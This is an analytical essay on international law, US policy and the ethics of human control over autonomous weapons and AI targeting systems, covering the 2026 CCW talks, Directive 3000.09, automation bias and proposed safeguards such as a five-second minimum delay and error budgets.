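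The committee also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, a duty that begins long before anyone is short of time. Yet the committee was lenient about NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which American planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office. It thought the aircrew were not criminally responsible because others had misidentified the target, and that senior leaders were not responsible because another agency had given them the wrong information. The United States paid compensation, but this reasoning can leave no individual to blame for an error in a shared database.

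Lawyers disagree about which checks are feasible when commanders are short of time because of their own plans. On one view, feasibility depends partly on military considerations, so if a fast pace has a sound military purpose, the only feasible checks are those it leaves time for.

The opposing view is that the time available for verification includes the planning period, because the Protocol places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". On this view, a check that staff could have made a month earlier was feasible, even if nobody could have made it on the day of the attack.

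Under the international law of state responsibility, a state cannot use distress as an excuse for breaking a rule if it brought the distress on itself. A shortage of time is only partly parallel, because it affects whether there was a breach at all rather than excusing one, so this rule does not settle the dispute.

No article of the Protocol settles the question either. For fixed targets, the second view seems stronger. Staff could have checked the school building at Minab at any time before the war, and it would be odd if commanders could reduce their legal duties by listing more targets. The first view is more persuasive for targets that appear during the fighting, such as a missile launcher that will soon move. Even then, a commander who relies on the pace of operations should be able to explain what would have been lost by going slower.

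### How certain must an attacker be?

Courts and armies have described the required certainty in words. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether it was reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the target was a combatant. American rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. For strikes outside active war zones, President Obama's 2013 policy required "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt. This standard was stricter than the law required, and it suited operations in which officers could often watch a house for days.

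The American legal scholar Geoffrey Corn proposed in 2012 that military law could borrow from criminal procedure, in which the police need stronger evidence for a more intrusive step. In a 1982 survey by C. M. A. McCauliff, American judges on average put "probable cause", which justifies an arrest, at a little under 50% certainty and "beyond a reasonable doubt" at about 90%. Under the threshold rule, requiring 90% certainty would treat a wrongful engagement as nine times as bad as a missed threat. No court has adopted either figure for attacks in war.

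If the required certainty were set as a number, a military would have to admit how much error it tolerates. But the number could become a quota of permitted mistakes, and a crew under missile attack has no time to work out a probability. A target list that is 90% accurate overall may also contain some names that are almost certain and others that are little better than guesses. The duty to verify applies to each attack, so the list's overall accuracy doesn't excuse a strike on one of the guesses.

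### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department issued in 2012 and last rewrote in January 2023. The philosophical paper *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 3 November 2026) still cites the 2023 text as the department's definition. The definition covers any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no more human input. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override, such as Patriot in automatic mode, also count.

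The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the international talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level depends on the weapon, the setting and the task. The judgment may come well before the shot, as when a captain decides to switch on an automatic mode. The directive sets no minimum decision time and no maximum error rate.

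It does set some other limits. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or request further instructions. Designers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Testing must be realistic, and operators must have training and a display they can understand.

Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, along with the official in charge of research at the first and the official in charge of acquisition at the second. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive these reviews, but not the legal review of the weapon.

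Some defences are exempt from senior review. The main exemption applies to a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages objects, not people.
- Its purpose is "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It protects an installation or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it.

A ship's close-in gun is a clear example. In a saturation attack, more missiles or drones arrive than a crew could handle one by one. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

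The main exemption fairly closely follows the distinction between imposed and chosen time pressure. It applies when an attacker has set the deadline, not when commanders want to strike 1,000 buildings in a day. It removes only the senior review, so the duties to test the weapon, train its crew and obey the law of armed conflict remain. But an operator counts as a supervisor whether they have ten seconds or a minute, so some of the weapons whose crews have the least time also get the least outside scrutiny.

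The directive also largely leaves out decision support systems such as Maven, because it governs weapons. And because it is department policy rather than statute, the Pentagon's new board for removing barriers to military AI could in principle waive senior review.

### The draft rules on human control

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, has been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days to draft elements of a possible agreement.

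GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon could make on its own;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
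- make sure that someone could deactivate it "in a timely manner", or that it could disable itself.

People would exercise most of this control before the attack, when they have time to think, so the approach is workable for missile defence, where nobody can consider each shot. But a limit on target types wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because Patriot had classified the jet as a missile. The draft contained no equivalent of the five-second minimum that ARI proposes.

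Under the draft, states should take measures to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but no measures were named. In the final week of talks, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", arguing that reducing bias is one of the precautions the law already requires. Peru suggested "to the extent feasible" in a related paragraph on bias, which would make the duty depend on the time available.

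Delegates also argued about how well an operator must be able to predict what a weapon will do. Australia and Singapore wanted an adverb such as "adequately" before "predictable", and Britain preferred "sufficiently". Like "reasonable certainty", these words don't specify an acceptable error rate.

In *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a JURIST commentary, the law lecturer Elliot Winter criticises the draft for leaving out the operator's ability to intervene during an attack. Winter cites Amanda Musco Eklund's survey of the standards that scholars have proposed. Some standards would require the ability to cancel or suspend an attack, others would require "sufficient time for deliberation", and the strictest would require direct control "at all times". Winter favours the stricter standards. Applied literally, they would rule out the active protection systems on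 tanks, which react in thousandths of a second. Tim McFarland, whom Winter also cites, finds no rule in existing law that forbids some reliance on machines.

### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after changing much of the draft. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report required control and human judgment, and included measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria replied that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

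States also interpret the remaining wording differently. Hours before the adoption, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use, according to a United Nations transcript of the session.

The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch explained that neither the designer's purpose nor the system's primary function matters. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to qualify even in semi-automatic mode, because its crew could switch it to automatic.

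Critics think the definition may cover too much. Lundgren and Wood point out that a weapon built to hit only objects can still kill, for example when debris falls on a town. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that the definition refers to weapons and components "operating together", where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. A networked sensor or analysis program might then count as part of an autonomous weapon, and need a legal review, just because it could feed data to the weapon. The definition could therefore cover some decision support software that the American directive leaves out, although Sari doubts that the group intended so wide a reach.

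The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, considered the draft strong enough to start treaty negotiations but wanted two additions. In August, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which is a military target only while they use it and may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. Defences against incoming missiles would remain lawful under both proposals. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise judged the adopted text incomplete but sufficient for negotiations.

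### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold, who supports a treaty, writes that the majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. By two in the morning on the last day, the text no longer promised a treaty and committed states only to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. At half past three the conference settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

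The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write that instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide whether it should be binding only after it is written. The table shows the main positions during the autumn.

| State or group | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A legally binding protocol | JURIST |
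| United States | Voluntary norms instead of immediate treaty prohibitions | JURIST |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own methods of human control | United Nations |
| China | Further rules within the Convention, under a mandate acceptable to all | United Nations |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate within the Convention that can win broad support | United Nations |
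| Turkey | No step towards a binding instrument | United Nations |

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the deal was better than nothing. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty made elsewhere could avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but those two countries have many of the weapons in question and would not be bound unless they joined.

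### The United States, China and Congress

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account did include a commitment to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

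Neither phrase specifies what a person must do. A person is "involved" whether they approve each attack, can veto it or switched the system on that morning. Both governments had made a narrower and clearer commitment earlier, in November 2024, when they published statements that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Congress has also concentrated on nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A stricter bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, would have barred federal money for any system that launches nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. For conventional weapons, the requirement of human judgment still rests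 mainly on Directive 3000.09, which a defence secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

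## Can a person with seconds to decide exercise meaningful control?

Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group, based its case for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't really in control. Both are easy to accept, but they leave open what the person must know and be able to do, and whether ten seconds is enough time.

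### Two conditions for control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. It adapts both from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see an excellent reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to do it. On this theory, that person's decisions don't respond to reasons in the way responsibility requires.

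Tracking means that the people and machines together respond to the human reasons that matter. If a commander wants to destroy missiles and spare airliners, the system must hold fire on airliners in a wide range of circumstances. A run of correct answers isn't enough. The two philosophers cite image-recognition software that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies, but did so by checking for snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

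Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

Neither condition requires that person to be present when the weapon fires. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Van den Hoven similarly argues that pilots should check before a flight whether the cockpit's automation will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent.

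Suppose a Patriot crew has ten seconds to veto an automatic launch. In 2003 the software responded to a flight path that a missile and a descending jet can share, much as the image software responded to snow. A veto can make up for this failure of tracking only if three things happen:

P(veto prevents a wrongful engagement) = P(someone looks at the contact in time) × P(they have information that contradicts the label) × P(they act on it before launch)

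Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented values of 90%, 20% and 60%, the veto would prevent 11% of wrongful engagements. Raising the third value to 90% with a longer window would increase that to 16%, while raising the second to 60% with better information would increase it to 32%, even with the original ten seconds. A working link to headquarters might therefore help more than extra time, although crews with more time can also gather more information.

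Earlier decisions have to satisfy the tracing condition, because nobody can learn a system's weaknesses in ten seconds. The officer who switches on automatic mode can satisfy it by knowing what the software tends to confuse and what traffic to expect, and by accepting responsibility for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a possible failure in which programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. The Army came close to this in 2003, because crews had learned to trust automatic mode even though Hawley had published a warning about it years before.

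By this standard, a ten-second veto can contribute to meaningful control but can't provide it alone. The standard is less helpful in deciding how much error is acceptable, because the two philosophers say that users may need to set a reasonable threshold for reliability but don't say where. Two officers could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether attacking one airliner in 10,000 satisfies them. Meaningful control also doesn't make an attack lawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control in this sense, and is culpable for that reason.

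### The case against a short veto

Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, sorts weapons into five levels, from a person who deliberates about a target before starting any attack to a program that attacks without human involvement. At level 3 a person must approve the attack, and at level 4 a person has a limited time to veto it. ICRAC, a group of scientists who campaign on the issue, published a web version of his argument. Its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* rejects approval because of automation bias. It also rejects the short veto, which it argues makes that bias worse and leaves "no room for doubt or deliberation".

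ICRAC also objects that human veto reverses a legal presumption. Attackers must by law presume, in cases of doubt, that a person is a civilian, but under human veto the attack goes ahead if a doubtful or distracted operator does nothing.

This is a strong objection to weapons that attack people or buildings. It is weaker for a ship's last defences, which target missiles rather than civilians, because the crew may be killed if they must approve firing and freeze. The objection becomes stronger as civilian air traffic increases, since the object on the radar might be an airliner. The psychological half of ICRAC's case is less certain than the legal half. In one laboratory experiment, people checked more carefully when the system would act unless they stopped it.

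Campaigners generally want a person to judge each attack. Peter Asaro, who delivered ICRAC's statement to the international talks in 2019, accepted a distinction between control by design and control in use, but he wanted operators, commanders and planners to make clear judgements about every attack "at the time of that attack".

ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists what a supervisor would need for meaningful control: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a physical control or communication link for doing so. It cautions that even then supervision is "not a panacea". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire and may have had a minute to decide, but they lacked awareness of the situation.

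### Control before the shot

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues nearly the opposite in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He says last-second overrides are the least reliable way to correct a machine's errors, because a rushed operator has the same information as the machine and less capacity to process it.

Santoro gives the example of soldiers who have intelligence linking a white van to a threat and then see one approaching. They consider how it is moving, the time of day, and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He responds similarly to the objection that combat is too varied for a model, arguing that a situation too new for software trained on extensive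 data is probably too new for one exhausted person as well.

Santoro therefore proposes that senior people use doctrine and rules of engagement to set the balance between missed threats and wrongful engagements in advance. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in its pattern of engagements, instead of second-guessing individual attacks.

The argument works well when the operator and the machine have the same information, but sometimes they don't. Aboard USS Gettysburg, the most useful evidence was a pilot's voice on the radio asking the ship to stop shooting. The model in use may also lack a cue that engineers could have added. The Army, for example, did not give Patriot a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile before the war, though it could have.

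A failing system is hard to detect if it seldom fires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault raises the share of engagements that are wrongful from 0.1% to 2%, and that the operator becomes suspicious after two errors. The operator would have only a 12% chance of seeing two or more errors in the next 30 engagements, and Patriot made only 11 engagements in the 2003 war. An operator would do better to watch how the machine labels everything it tracks, because a false label can reveal the fault before anyone fires. But watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, and the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cites SIPRI (2020) as finding that such monitoring holds people's attention poorly.

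Mark Roorda also places control in the planning. He argues that if commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures, nobody has to supervise the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be exercised before the attack, but doubt that procedures guarantee it. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy, whether it could operate lawfully in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could take it over. A general who is ordered to consider all this may still not know enough to do it.

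In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) asks whether people could authorise a weapon's actions in advance by contract, including actions too fast for them to follow. Such a contract would resemble the instructions patients leave about their future treatment. A written directive would help with tracing, because it could record which risks a particular commander had accepted. It would help less with tracking, because it could cover only situations that somebody had foreseen.

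Santoro argues that everyone in the chain carries some responsibility, in proportion to their fault. An engineer who followed the protocols in good faith is less responsible than one who ignored a known defect. Military law already separates mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing. But when many people share responsibility, prosecutors may charge none of them, as happened after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Santoro doesn't explain how military justice would avoid that.

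### Are people the better judges?

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgment by recounting his own mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers.

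Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but in close ground combat he would still leave the decision to a person. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers work out which from context and behaviour, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace.

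His story is better evidence for a machine that flags contradictions than for human judgment, which failed even though every report agreed. The claim that AI can never make such judgments is a prediction, and AI has improved quickly at other tasks that seemed to require understanding. He may also be too optimistic about how orderly airspace is, since crews shot down the Tornado, the Iranian airliner and the Super Hornet in airspace that was supposed to be orderly.

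Heller thinks, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and whose judgment isn't distorted by fear. He describes a 1993 experiment in which Perrin, Barnett and Walrath gave trained naval air-defence officers six realistic scenarios of 18 minutes each. The officers neglected base rates, paid too little attention to the reliability of their sources, and favoured evidence for the conclusion they had already reached. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. Each scenario lasted much longer than a missile attack, so extra time doesn't necessarily remove these biases.

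Heller adds that people who supervise machines may trust them too much or too little, and that they make mistakes when they have to switch abruptly from passive watching to hard thinking. He considers real-time control impossible when a swarm of weapons chooses targets together.

He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Before a battle, people would select a lawful target or class of targets and confirm that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. The people certifying the weapon would be calmer than an operator in combat and have time to consult others.

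Calm people also make serious mistakes. Staff had years to correct the database entry for the Minab school, and nobody was under fire when Patriot's designers defined an anti-radiation missile too broadly. Certification also needs good evidence, which may take thousands of trials if errors are rare. Heller's belief that machines will soon obey the law better than soldiers is plausible for some tasks, but it can't replace those trials. He also seems too pessimistic about training, since people who saw an aid fail during practice were more likely to check it later.

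Heller's argument depends on who makes fewer mistakes. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do, so no trial could answer their objection. A ten-second veto would do little to answer it either, because the person would have hardly any time to make an independent choice.

### Control over recommendations

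Most of this debate concerns weapons that can attack by themselves. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) also apply the standard of meaningful human control to decision support systems, where a person formally makes every decision but may not be able to check the system's advice. They want people to be able to assess whether the system's conclusions are true, form a considered judgment about its recommendations, and predict the consequences of following them.

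They give the person three roles: to catch the machine's failures, to be accountable, and to exercise moral judgment. They think the first matters most with decision support, because signing off on each strike is only a façade if the person can't detect a mistake.

Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish "inherent" from "induced" scarcity of time, which is close to the distinction between imposed and chosen time pressure. Their example of inherent scarcity is nuclear warning. Some advocates hope that AI will detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. But officers would have to verify its warning, and if the warning were hard to interpret, verification might use up all the time saved. If AI detected a launch two minutes sooner but its warning took three minutes longer to check than a conventional one (both figures are invented), leaders would have a minute less to decide.

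They give Gaza as an example of induced scarcity. Sources told +972 Magazine that automation had increased target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. The Israeli military disputes much of this reporting.

The figures come from reports about different systems, so they can't be combined into a workload for any one team. But a single reviewer on an eight-hour shift could give each of 100 targets nearly five minutes. If the figure of 100 is right, a reviewer who spent seconds on each may have been responding more to superiors' expectations than to a shortage of time. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who wrongly overrules the machine will be blamed, while one who accepts its bad advice can blame the machine. Longer reviews wouldn't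 remove this incentive to accept the machine's advice.

Their legal conclusion is less convincing. They argue that by using a system known to be wrong in about 10% of cases, Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it had no right to attack, and so broke the law. But some mistakes are virtually certain in any large campaign. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, a force that attacked 13,000 targets would expect 13 wrongful attacks. They would need to explain why 10% is too high, for example by showing that reviewers could easily have lowered the rate.

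Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that control over AI-supported weapons can be meaningful. Her reasons are that people tend to defer to computers, can't follow a neural network's reasoning, and can't reflect at the speed the system works. She also argues that the machine is more than a tool, because it shapes what the operator notices and considers possible. This fits a ranked target list well, since the operator may never see what the software left out. But some systems are less opaque than others. An engineer can read and change the few rules that make Phalanx fire, and a commander can learn them in an afternoon.

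### The five-second minimum

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. The rule would be easy to write into software and to audit. It would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when an immediate decision isn't necessary.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of drivers who take back control from an automated car. According to ARI, drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal understanding of the road. Their understanding improves with more time up to about seven seconds, and little after that. ARI chose five seconds as the middle of the range.

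The comparison with driving is loose because a driver looks up and sees the road, whereas an operator sees a symbol and a confidence score. The operator may need to look up a flight plan or call another unit to find out whether the symbol is an airliner, which takes far more than seven seconds. Even if the comparison were exact, the same studies would support a minimum of seven seconds at least as well as one of five.

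ARI also cites combat research in which identification became much less effective when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds, and it treats this as the upper limit on useful delay. But the people in that research were working with old data. An operator who pauses for ten seconds while the display keeps updating still sees current positions, so the research can't establish how long a review should last.

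ARI would exempt defences against incoming projectiles, which is reasonable because projectiles move so fast. In five seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres, while a boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 100 metres. ARI would also let commanders waive the rule for operational reasons. This is harder to defend when a commander has chosen to create the time pressure, because the same commander could then suspend the rule meant to limit it.

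The Tornado is an awkward example for the proposal. Whether the crew had under ten seconds, as ARI says, or about a minute, a five-second minimum would hardly have helped, and ARI concedes that it wouldn't have fixed the problem. The exemption would probably have ruled out the minimum anyway, because Patriot had labelled the jet an incoming missile. If the machine's label determines whether a case is exempt, the crew loses the protection in the very cases where the label is wrong.

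The rule also would not have slowed the campaigns that prompted much of the concern. Even a single team working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, and the disputed figure for Lavender is 20 seconds, both well above the rule's five.

The minimum delay would matter most for autonomous weapons that could otherwise attack a vehicle or a person the moment they recognised one. But if ten recommendations appear together and their five-second delays run at the same time, one operator has on average half a second for each. The rule would be stronger if the delay started when a person opened a particular target's file and ran for only one target at a time.

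ARI argues that a short delay would do little harm because American systems already cope with slow data links, although it accepts that a long one could favor an enemy without such a rule. It describes five seconds as a minimum and would let commanders require more. But a military might treat the minimum as sufficient and cite a log entry showing a five-second delay as proof that someone exercised judgment.

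### Other safeguards

| Measure | What it can prevent | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | Attacks that start before anyone can react | False reassurance | Chosen time pressure, with autonomous weapons |
| Limits on area, duration and target type | Attacks on objects that the weapon need not have considered | Threats outside the limits get through | Imposed time pressure |
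| Cap on targets per reviewer | Approval without a real check | More staff or fewer strikes | Chosen |
| Options without a ranked favourite | Deference to a single wrong recommendation | Time to compare the options | Chosen |
| Display of changing reliability | Trust in a sensor or model that is failing | Another thing to read, and possibly too little trust | Both |
| Independent cross-checks | Errors that come from a single source | False alerts, which people must resolve | Chosen, or imposed if automatic |
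| Error budget | Repetition of the same error | Loss of the system while it is suspended | Chosen |

Limits on area, duration and target type are the most useful way to control a defence against incoming missiles, because people set them before a missile appears. They reduce the number of harmless objects that a mistake could affect. Suppose six airliners an hour pass through a ship's firing zone. Leaving automatic mode on all day exposes 144 airliners to a possible error, while switching it on only for the two hours when an attack is likely exposes 12. However, a missile may arrive during the other 22 hours, when automatic mode is off.

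Governments can also change the environment in which a weapon operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't safely interact with cyclists. Similarly, in air defence, a government can set a safe corridor for returning jets, or it can close its airspace to airliners, as Iran could have done in 2020.

A display that shows how well the equipment is currently working can help a crew even in ten seconds, if the message is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contact is 10% likely to be hostile, hostile aircraft never answer an identification query, and 5% of friendly ones fail to answer. With working equipment, a missing reply raises the chance that the contact is hostile to 69%. If the ship's own equipment is broken, no aircraft can answer, so a missing reply leaves the chance at 10%. A red light labelled "identification not working"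 would let the crew know which figure applied.

A machine can't always detect its own failure, especially when an AI model's input is unlike its training data. Frequent warnings may also lead people to reject good advice. However, the West Point cadets relied less on an adviser they believed was still in testing, which suggests that some users will respond sensibly to information about reliability.

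The other measures need time that a crew under missile attack doesn't have. For a rushed campaign, the most direct remedy is a cap on targets per reviewer. If each check must take at least ten minutes, one person can review at most 48 targets in an eight-hour shift, and reviewing 1,000 takes 21 shifts. A cap can't limit how many missiles an enemy fires, but a ship can divide the sky among several operators. A cap also can't make reviewers look carefully, so it would work better if superiors stopped judging staff by how many targets they approved.

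A system that offers options without ranking a favourite fits Sharkey's level 2, in which a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. Schwarz describes an American armoured-vehicle system, ATLAS, that was designed to list "objects of interest" without determining whether they are hostile, so the gunner has to make that judgment. However, experiments have produced conflicting results on whether removing the recommendation reduces automation bias. People may also treat the first item on a list as the favourite, and however the list is arranged, it won't show a target or a school that the software omitted.

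An independent cross-check compares the target with information from another source. Palantir's targeting software offers such checks, called "collateral concern" checks. The company told Air & Space Forces Magazine that no-strike lists can be out of date, and that it could add phone locations and recent photographs from social media (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*). The user chooses the radius, the data and the number of checks, so a hurried user might run very few checks. A military could set a minimum that staff can't reduce during an operation.

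The second source has to be independent of the first. In a hypothetical case where two sources each miss 20% of schools, together they miss only 4% if their errors are unrelated, but still 20% if one was copied from the other. At Minab, a public map might well have shown what the military database missed. Even a check that works adds work for staff, who would have 50 extra files to examine if it wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 targets. Missile crews can use cross-checks only if machines make the comparison, as when nuclear warning officers receive both satellite and radar data.

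Some campaigners consider such measures inadequate. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. A halt would prevent the errors these systems make, but it might also allow errors they would have caught. Commanders could also keep the same pace using older methods and the same old database.

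An error budget would allow an AI targeting system to operate until it had caused a set amount of harm. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson takes the idea from software engineering, where developers whose service fails more often than agreed stop releasing new versions until they have understood and fixed the problem. Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend the system's use in comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development, but wouldn't require such a suspension.

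A single grave event triggers Hudson's rule, whereas a true budget would set the number of errors allowed. If a military allowed wrongful engagements in 0.1% of 13,000 strikes, it would suspend the system after the thirteenth wrongful engagement. Stating that number would be politically painful, but it would make the accepted error rate public. The budget would also have to account for undetected errors.

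Delay weakens both versions. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so if investigators took five days to confirm an error, the force would attack about 1,700 more targets in the meantime. A provisional pause based on credible early evidence would be faster, but an enemy could try to trigger it with false reports. Either version also gives officers a reason not to look for mistakes.

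Suspending a ship's missile defence could cause more deaths than it prevented. The US Air Force's 2003 order to Patriot units was in effect a stop rule, and it carried the same risk. For missile defence, a narrower response would be safer, such as closing one zone to automatic fire or removing one faulty rule. In a planned campaign, commanders can usually postpone strikes on fixed targets while investigators check the data. An authority outside the campaign should decide when to stop, because a commander under pressure to keep striking has a reason to find that errors are still within the accepted limit.
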